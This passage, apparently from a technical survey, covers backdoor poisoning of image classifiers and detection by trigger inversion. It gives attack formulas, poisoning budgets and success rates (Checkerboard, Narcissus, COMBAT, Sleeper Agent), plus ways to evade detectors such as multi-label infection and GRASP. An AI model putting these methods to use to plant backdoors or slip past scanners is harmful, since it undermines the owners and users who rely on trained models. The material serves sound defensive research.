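The attack succeeds less often in harder settings. In a test that matched features from an earlier layer, the success rate fell from 50% to 35% when the victim retrained three layers instead of one. In a classifier with 20 classes, the rate was 69% for a single source class but 31% when the trigger had to work on all the other classes, where guessing would give 5%. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, the rate was 36%.

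*Sleeper Agent* (2021) describes its method as the first hidden-trigger attack that works reliably on networks trained from scratch. The method matches gradients instead of features. The attacker designs the poisoned images so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction that would make the network classify stamped images as the target class. That direction changes during training, so the attacker periodically retrains the surrogate models on the current poison.

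### Triggers optimised on a surrogate model

The stripes of Barni and colleagues came from judgement. An attacker with a surrogate model h can search for a better signal δ, much as Liao and colleagues did for one of their additive triggers, by minimising the average of

L(h(x + δ), t), with no entry of δ larger than ε

A low loss means that δ strongly shifts h's prediction towards the target label t. The attacker then uses δ in the same way as the stripes. Narcissus, a 2023 attack, uses this approach to produce one array for all images.

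COMBAT (2024) trains a generator g, a network that makes a different faint trigger g(x) for each image, so x + g(x) replaces x + δ. A surrogate trained only on clean images is a poor stand-in for the victim, whose training set will contain poisoned images. COMBAT therefore alternates between training the surrogate with the generator's current triggers and adjusting the generator to the updated surrogate.

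Yang and colleagues reran both attacks in 2026 with very little poisoned data. For the optimised attacks, the surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18s. The table gives success rates when the trigger had the same strength in training and in use. IN-100 contains photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 20 images | CIFAR-100, 50 images | IN-100, 520 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
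| Sine wave | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| *Sleeper Agent*, one source class | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 11.4% | 10.3% |
| COMBAT | 6.1% | 4.8% | 57.7% |

The low figures reflect the tight poisoning budget more than the attacks. No pixel value could change by more than 10 levels on the first two datasets, or 16 on IN-100. The 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were 0.4% of a class, whereas Barni and colleagues had poisoned at least 20% of a class with a signal of up to 20 levels.

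Invisible Poison, a 2021 attack, shows how much the cap on pixel changes can matter. It makes a trigger image look like noise and blends it in equal parts with the photograph. Guo and colleagues report a success rate above 90% with 0.5% of the target class poisoned. In the rerun, with 0.4% of the class poisoned and pixel changes capped at 10 levels, the success rate was 0.6%.

Making the trigger 1.5 times as strong at test time helped COMBAT more than it helped Narcissus. COMBAT rose to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on IN-100, while Narcissus reached 1% and 19%.

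### A trigger from a formula

The attack that Yang and colleagues proposed, Checkerboard, needs no surrogate and no search. Counting rows u and columns v from 0, the trigger is

g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v)

T(x) = clip(x + αg)

It brightens every second pixel by α and darkens the others by α, equally in all three colour channels. With α = 10, the corner values 110, 120, 150 and 160 from the earlier example become 120, 110, 140 and 170. The 2 × 2 filter that detected the opaque stamp now gives +40 or −40 at every position in this image, instead of 0. That is far less than the 510 it gave for the stamp, but the filter has 961 positions in a CIFAR-10 image.

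The derivation starts from the question of which change δ makes triggered images easiest to separate from clean ones. Take a filter with weights w. The trigger shifts its average response by α(w·δ), while ordinary images make the response vary by wᵀΣw, where Σ is their covariance matrix. The usual measure of separation is the squared shift divided by the sum of the two groups' variances:

(α w·δ)² / (2wᵀΣw)

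The best filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the matched filter that Seddik and Seddik also found. Putting it into the formula gives

(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

so, as in the theories described earlier, the best trigger lies where images vary least.

An attacker without data can't calculate Σ. Yang and colleagues therefore replace it with an assumption: neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar. They also require the same pattern g in every colour channel. Up to a constant factor, the quantity to maximise becomes

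λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

The first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours and the second over all pixels, with λ and β positive. Every gᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so a pair contributes at most 4λ and a pixel at most β. Only the checkerboard and its negative, with light and dark swapped, reach both limits everywhere, so they maximise the expression whatever the values of λ and β.

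On CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images and α = 10, the trigger succeeded 95.72% of the time against a ResNet-18, averaged over five runs with one target class. The average success rate over all ten target classes was 93.04%. A network trained on clean data gave the target label to 5.2% of images with the trigger, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning. With only one poisoned image, the success rate was 74%.

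Yang and colleagues tested other patterns under the same conditions, and their results can be used to check how well the derivation explains this. The middle column, calculated here for a 32 × 32 image, counts the neighbouring pairs with opposite signs. Patterns with more of these pairs score better on the first sum.

| Pattern | Neighbouring pairs with opposite signs | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
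| Checkerboard of single pixels | 1,984 | 95.7% |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 84.0% |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 992 | 58.4% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 960 | 33.9% |
| Random signs | about 992 | 4.2% |

The formula correctly predicts the most effective trigger but ranks the others badly. Stripes and random signs have about the same score, yet their success rates differ by a factor of 14 to 20. This is probably because a single sliding filter can respond to regular stripes across the whole image, while random signs form a different pattern in each window.

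Yang and colleagues also computed a pattern from CIFAR-10's actual covariance, with colours free to differ, but it did no better, succeeding only 10% of the time. When they required the same pattern in each colour channel, the result looked like an imperfect checkerboard and succeeded 93% of the time. A network therefore may not learn a trigger even if it is easy to separate in pixel space.

The number of images needed also varies widely between datasets. On IN-100, 520 poisoned images gave a success rate of 84%, and 460 gave 59%. Those 520 images are only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class, a share in the same range as the sine wave's. Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were harder to attack than convolutional networks. On a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 36% with 20 poisoned images and 54% with 100. The fine pattern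 is also fragile, since a strong blur reduced the success rate on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero.

As with earlier faint triggers, the attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time. With twenty training images poisoned at α = 4, the attack succeeded 37% of the time when the test-time trigger had the same strength, and 96% of the time at α = 10.

### Triggers in generated training images

People with few photographs sometimes enlarge their training set with an image generator. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, studied an attacker who controls this step. They used Stable Diffusion, which encodes a photograph as an array of numbers called a latent, adds noise to it, and removes the noise step by step before decoding the result into a new image. Their trigger changes the latent z partway through:

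z′ = (1 + w) ⊙ z + b

The arrays w and b are the same for every image. As in the other surrogate attacks, the attacker chooses them to minimise a surrogate model's loss for the target label. A limit on the distance between z′ and z keeps the change small, and the remaining steps smooth it further. In latent space, the formula is of the same kind as a blend, but the resulting pixel changes differ from image to image.

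Each photograph yielded four generated ones, and the attacker poisoned 20% of the enlarged target class. The success rate averaged 71.74% over six datasets, including 98% on a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 photographs per class and 40% on a dataset of 196 car models. In these tests, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. When the architectures differed, success ranged from 50% to 98% on the three datasets tested.

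Triggers that work on pixels did worse on generated images than on photographs. Narcissus's average success rate fell from 25% to 18% and COMBAT's from 23% to 8%, although the larger training sets contained five times as many poisoned images. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a clean model staying more confident in the correct class when the attacker adds the trigger to a generated image. On ten ImageNet classes, its average confidence was 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for generated images. This agrees with the score model, in which the trigger contributes little when s(x) is high. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because on a dataset of pets it hardly changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, and COMBAT's success rate still fell from 18% to 4%.

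### A natural feature with false labels

An attacker who can change labels but not images has to find a trigger that the training images already contain. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the basic method, which is to choose a feature that only some of the images have and give those images the target label.

The weakness is that the feature also occurs in ordinary test images, which the network then misclassifies. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* that earlier attacks of this kind often reduced clean accuracy by more than eight percentage points before their success rate passed 50%.

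Their own attack learns which feature to use. A generator G takes an image x, its class y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1, and returns a modified image. Three requirements shape its training:

- A second network, D, tries to tell the generated images from real ones, which keeps the feature close to what real images contain.
- A third network, Q, tries to read c from the generated image, which makes the two versions easy to tell apart.
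- All three networks receive y, and c is independent of it, which encourages a feature that varies within each class, such as the background colour.

In one formula, G and Q minimise, and D maximises,

E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c, y), y))] − λ E[log Q(c | G(x, c, y), y)]

where E is the average over images and values of c. The attacker then runs Q on the real training images from other classes and relabels those with the strongest signs of c = 1. At test time, G adds the feature to a new image. For this it needs the image's true class, which the attacker has to supply.

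Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound:

attack success rate ≥ 1 − e − d

Here e is how often the network fails to give the target label to images like the relabelled ones, and d measures how much the generated images, as a group, differ from those images. If e is 2% and d is 5%, the attack succeeds at least 93% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker relabelled 225 images, or 0.5% of those outside the target class. Xu and colleagues give the success rate as 97.9% in one place and 100% in another, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the training set still reached 90% success. On CIFAR-100, success fell from 92% to 46% when the attacker relabelled 0.1% of the images instead of 0.5%.

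Darkness, a simpler feature, worked less well. The attack succeeded 43% of the time when the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images were relabelled and a generator was trained without Q to imitate them.

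## Recovering the mask and pattern from a trained model

A user who downloads or buys a trained network usually doesn't get the training data to inspect. The user can still search for a stamp that makes the network assign one label to images of every class, a method called trigger inversion.

Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as Neural Cleanse. It assumes the defender has the network's weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. For each label, the method looks for the smallest stamp that sends nearly every image to that label, then compares the sizes. In a backdoored network, the attacker's stamp does this for the target label, so the smallest one can't be larger than the attacker's. Other labels have no planted trigger, so a stamp for one of them probably has to change much more of the image.

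### Searching with a fractional mask

The search uses the stamp formula, with one mask entry per pixel:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

A 32 × 32 image has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible binary masks, or about 10³⁰⁸. That is far too many to try, so Neural Cleanse uses the fractional mask described earlier. If a pixel is 160 and the pattern's value there is 255, raising the mask entry by 0.01 brightens the pixel by 0.95 levels. The network's gradient then gives how that change affects the loss.

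For each label t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average of L(f(x′), t) + λ Σ mᵢⱼ

The first term is low when the network f gives stamped images the label t. The second term penalises large masks by multiplying the mask size by a weight λ, so a mask entry grows only while its growth lowers the average loss by more than λ per unit. Without this penalty, the search could set the whole mask to 1 and make p a photograph of a bird, which would produce the label t on any network that recognises birds. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the stamp kept working on more than 99% of the images.

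### The outlier test

Repeating the search for every label gives one mask size per label. Suppose a ten-class network returns these sizes:

12, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 82, 86, 90

1. The median is 72.
2. The distances from the median are 60, 14, 10, 6, 2, 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. Their own median, called the median absolute deviation, is 10.
3. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 14.8. For normally distributed sizes, this would estimate the standard deviation.
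4. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 14.8. The label with the 12-pixel mask has an index of 60 / 14.8 = 4.0, and the next smallest mask has an index of 0.9.

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its anomaly index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here it flags only the first label.

The ordinary mean and standard deviation would be less sensitive because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. For these numbers, the mean is about 68 and the standard deviation about 21, so the 12-pixel mask is only 2.7 standard deviations from the mean.

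### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks, four they had poisoned themselves and two from Liu and colleagues, who design the pattern to excite chosen neurons. The infected label had an anomaly index above 3 in all six, while no label reached 2 in the clean versions of the same networks.

The test also raised false alarms, flagging 23 uninfected labels in the poisoned face network with 1,283 people and a single uninfected label in one of Liu and colleagues' networks. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would cross the threshold by chance, or 29 out of 1,282, so 23 false alarms are unsurprising. But chance can't fully explain them, because the test raised none in the clean version of the face network.

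Searching all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut this to 1.3 hours, and the test still found the infected label.

All the recovered stamps worked on more than 97.5% of images, but they were smaller than the attackers' stamps. Size in this table is the sum of the mask entries.

| Network | True mask size | Recovered mask size | Recovered share |
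| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| Video faces | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| Photographs of faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.1 | 30% |
| Liu and colleagues, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% |

In the first four networks, the recovered trigger was in the right place and looked roughly like the original, though on colour images many of its pixels weren't white. In the last two, it differed from the original in both position and appearance.

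### Why the recovered stamp differs from the planted one

The search is for the smallest stamp that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker used. For example, the 2 × 2 checkerboard filter from earlier gives 510 for the full stamp, and its detector had a threshold of 500. If training had produced a threshold of 250 instead, blackening just two of the four pixels in the example image would give 110 + 160 = 270, enough to activate the detector. The penalty on mask size would then remove the other two pixels from the recovered stamp.

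A network may also have learned a slightly different colour or shape from the one in its training images. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) goes further and argues that a poisoned classifier has no secret trigger. Its method computes adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then picks colours or cuts pieces from them. The method produced several working triggers without access to the original trigger or the training data.

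In the networks from Liu and colleagues, the recovered and original triggers also differ in how strongly they activate neurons. The recovered square raised the average activity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor from 2.1 to 8.1, while the original raised it to 17.1. In the traffic-sign network, the two values were much closer, at 270 and 304.

### Large triggers and many target labels

The outlier test fails if the attacker's stamp is about as large as the stamps that other labels need. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic signs beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for video faces, where uninfected labels need larger stamps. Squares this large are easy for a person to see.

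A trigger that covers the whole image can still have a small recovered mask, and detection depends on the size of the smallest stamp that works. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested a faint chessboard pattern that changes every pixel by three levels, and Neural Cleanse identified the target label in all 50 runs on CIFAR-10.

An attacker can also make the comparison fail by infecting many labels. If five of the ten hypothetical labels had masks of 12 to 20 pixels and the rest had masks of 74 to 90, the median would fall between the two groups, and no label would have an index above 1. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. The search still recovered the right stamps, so a cautious defender could inspect them or repair every label without waiting for the test to flag one.

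When several triggers share a target label, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different places, all with the same target label. After three rounds of detection and repair, each square worked on fewer than 5% of images.

### Searching without a mask

Even when a small stamp exists, gradient descent may not find it. The formula multiplies the mask m by the pattern p, so changing the pattern has almost no effect where m is close to 0, and changing the mask has almost no effect where p is close to the input image x. Tao, Shen and colleagues showed in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that Neural Cleanse often ends up with hundreds of tiny mask values that it can't remove without the trigger failing.

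They dropped the mask and gave every pixel value two adjustable numbers, b₊ for brightening and b₋ for darkening:

x′ = clip(x + 255 · ½(tanh b₊ + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh b₋ + 1))

The tanh function is nearly flat at both ends, so the search can settle at the lower end, where the pixel hardly changes, or at the upper end, where it changes by up to 255 levels. A separate penalty keeps the number of changed pixels low. The trigger is additive, but because pixel values are clipped, it can reproduce a black-and-white stamp exactly, though not a grey one.

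Both methods searched an unpoisoned ImageNet network for a pattern that makes it classify sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28% of new images. The method without a mask changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%, in less than half the time. Keeping only the 822 strongest pixels of the Neural Cleanse pattern lowered its success rate to 22%.

Attackers can make the search harder. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a technique called GRASP alters how quickly the network's output changes around triggered images. It bypassed gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

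### Triggers for one source class

Neural Cleanse looks for a stamp that works on images of all classes. If the backdoor affects only stop signs, such a stamp may not exist. To find these backdoors, Wang and colleagues search every pair of source and target labels separately, and this detected a backdoor that affected one pair of labels in a digit classifier. Ten labels have only 90 ordered pairs, but 1,283 labels have 1.6 million, which would take about nine months at the 14.6 seconds per search they measured.

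K-Arm, one of the detectors in the TrojAI report, leaves some searches unfinished. It runs a few steps on one candidate, then chooses the next partly by how small its trigger is and how fast it is shrinking. The choice is also partly random, so a candidate whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still be picked again. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two methods that search for every label.

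One-to-one attacks spill over into other classes, which helps the defender. In the CIFAR-10 tests of class subspace orthogonalization, plain Neural Cleanse identified 94% of one-to-one patch backdoors. When the attacker reduced the spillover by adding stamped images with correct labels, it identified 48%.

### Moving the mask into the network's features

Warps, filters and triggers that vary with the image have no fixed mask and pattern in pixel space. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, kept the stamp formula but applied it to the numbers inside the network. They split the network after its last convolutional layer into a part A, which turns an image into features a = A(x), and a part B, which turns features into a label. Their method, FeatureRE, then searches for a mask m and pattern p for which

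B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ p) = t

A trigger works whatever else is in the picture, so triggered images should have nearly the same values for a few features, even if their pixels look very different. Plots of six kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 supported this.

Unlike pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, features have no fixed limits, so an unrestricted search could choose values that no image produces. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network, F, to alter images, and sets p to the average features of the altered images. F must keep each image close to the original and keep the masked features nearly the same across images. If the resulting pattern works on more than 80% of images, FeatureRE reports a backdoor. Its average detection accuracy was 93%.

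Looking only at features has its own blind spot. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, found that BTI-DBF, a later feature-space method, could miss the plain BadNets patch, because its features stood out less than those of more elaborate triggers. BTI-DBF looks for a feature mask that minimises

L(with the masked-in features only) − L(with the other features only)

This is meant to separate ordinary features from backdoor features. But the mask can become all ones, which leaves no features in the second term. Adding a penalty on the mask's size, as in Neural Cleanse, fixed this.

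BAN also changes the network's weights slightly, in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images. In a clean network, the resulting errors spread over many labels, whereas in a backdoored one they tend to concentrate on the target label. Keeping only the features outside the mask makes this difference clearer. BAN's detection rate was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's on average, and it ran 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10. However, its mask marks features rather than pixels, so it doesn't give the defender an image of the trigger to inspect.

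### Small stamps in clean networks

A small recovered trigger shows that the network has a weakness, but not that anyone planted it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 image and text networks trained normally on clean data. They found 315 "natural backdoors", at least one in every network. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

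In a VGG16 network for ImageNet, one patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, made the network assign a single label to 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images. This patch is smaller than the 24 × 24 square that Wang and colleagues planted in their network for photographs of faces, so the two cases can't be distinguished by size alone.

Tao, Wang and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. For example, if only one person in a collection of faces wears a certain pair of glasses, the glasses can become a trigger that makes the network identify other wearers as that person. An attacker who finds such a feature can use it without poisoning any data, so detecting it is still useful to the network's owner.

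Ex-Ray, another method in the TrojAI report, is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It finds the smallest set of neurons for which exchanging values between images of two classes makes the network swap the images' labels. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes. If a recovered trigger acts mostly through the same neurons, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check to Neural Cleanse raised its overall accuracy by 25%.

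False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. In the CIFAR-10 tests of class subspace orthogonalization, Neural Cleanse identified 90% of all-to-one patch backdoors but also raised false alarms in 28% of runs on clean networks. Suppose 1% of the networks on a download site have such a backdoor. Out of 10,000 networks, Neural Cleanse would flag about 90 backdoored ones and 2,772 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged networks would have a backdoor.

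### Detection results since late 2025

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), from December 2025, addresses one cause of these false alarms. A search for the label "bird" can succeed by drawing something that looks like a beak, in a clean network as well as a backdoored one. CSO makes that route expensive. It first uses ten clean images of the class to find the features that identify it. During the search, it then adds a penalty:

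average of max(0, cos(A(x′), v ⊙ A(b)))

Here b is a clean bird image and v is a mask that keeps the bird features. The cosine is 1 when two sets of features point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The penalty is therefore small for a stamp that works through a planted shortcut and larger for one that works by adding bird features.

The same penalty can be added to other detectors, such as MM-BD, which has no mask or pattern. MM-BD searches for a single image on which one label's score exceeds all the others by as much as possible. The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10 for all-to-one attacks at roughly the lowest poisoning rates that work. Each figure comes from 50 runs on ten networks.

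| Network's backdoor | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | MM-BD | with CSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| 3 × 3 patch | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| 3 × 3 patch, α = 0.2 | 5% | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Warp | 5% | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Image-dependent trigger | 5% | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Label-consistent attack | 5% | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |

CSO helped Neural Cleanse find more backdoors but did not reduce its false alarms on CIFAR-10. On 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged clean networks in 90% of runs without CSO and 72% with it. MM-BD with CSO gave the best results overall, even though MM-BD doesn't recover a stamp. Against Narcissus, the clean-label attack with an optimised faint trigger, CSO raised MM-BD's detection rate from 16% to 56%.

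In *LoRA as Oracle* (January 2026), Arazzi and Nocera look for the target label without reconstructing a trigger. They freeze the network and train one small adapter towards each label. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix W. For a layer with 512 × 512 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 262,144. They measure how large each adapter's change to W is and how closely it points in the same direction as W. If the weights already contain a shortcut to a label, the change should be small and well aligned with W. They scale both measurements by the median absolute deviation and pick the label with the most unusual combination.

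At a poisoning rate of 20%, across patch, blend and warp triggers on four datasets, this method identified the right target label for 86.7% of backdoored networks, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD, 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse scored low partly because of the warps, but it also found only about one in six targets for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, far below its results in the CSO tests. Its performance seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

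The adapters depend on a strong backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the list of suspect labels contained the true target only 42% of the time, even though it averaged about three labels. The method also produced a confident but false target label for a quarter of the 48 clean networks.

Narcissus was the hardest attack to detect. On CIFAR-10, the adapters and MM-BD each ranked the true target first in one of four architectures, K-Arm in none of four, and Neural Cleanse in neither of the two tested. Arazzi and Nocera didn't test CSO. When they ran the mask-and-pattern search on these networks, they found a compact stamp of about 30 to 50 pixels for every label that worked on roughly 96% of images. The true target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten in one network and the ninth smallest in another, so the outlier test couldn't single it out.

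*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) extends trigger inversion to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted the model to a customer's task. The method searches for an additive trigger for each class and needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the customer's classes.

### Repair by unlearning

Once a defender has a stamp that activates the backdoor, they can train the network to ignore it. They put the recovered stamp on clean images, keep the correct labels, and train a little further. In the score model, this pushes w back down.

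Wang and colleagues did this for one pass through a sample of clean data, usually a tenth of the training set, and put the stamp on 20% of the images in the sample. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger still worked.

| Network | Before | After unlearning the recovered stamp | After training on clean images only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
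| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Video faces | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Photographs of faces | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. The recovered stamp therefore doesn't have to match the original closely, as long as both activate the same detector inside the network.

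Pruning is less tolerant of differences between the recovered stamp and the original. When Wang and colleagues switched off 30% of the neurons in a layer of the network with the square, the recovered stamp's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the original's was still 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered stamp would have thought it had mostly worked.

Arazzi and Nocera make the model unlearn the recovered trigger by training only the adapter. If the search returns a large, diffuse mask, they train on clean images instead. The attack success rate fell to 19.9% on average, with a median of 9.7%. Two competing methods reduced the average further, but their clean accuracy was 64.5% and 54.6%, compared with 78.2% for adapter training.

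The method also removed Narcissus from CIFAR-10 networks when given the target label, leaving attack success rates between 0% and 8.7%. Without the label, it worked on three of the four architectures. On the fourth, a VGG-19, the list of suspected target labels didn't include the true one, and the trigger still worked on 76% of images after the repair.
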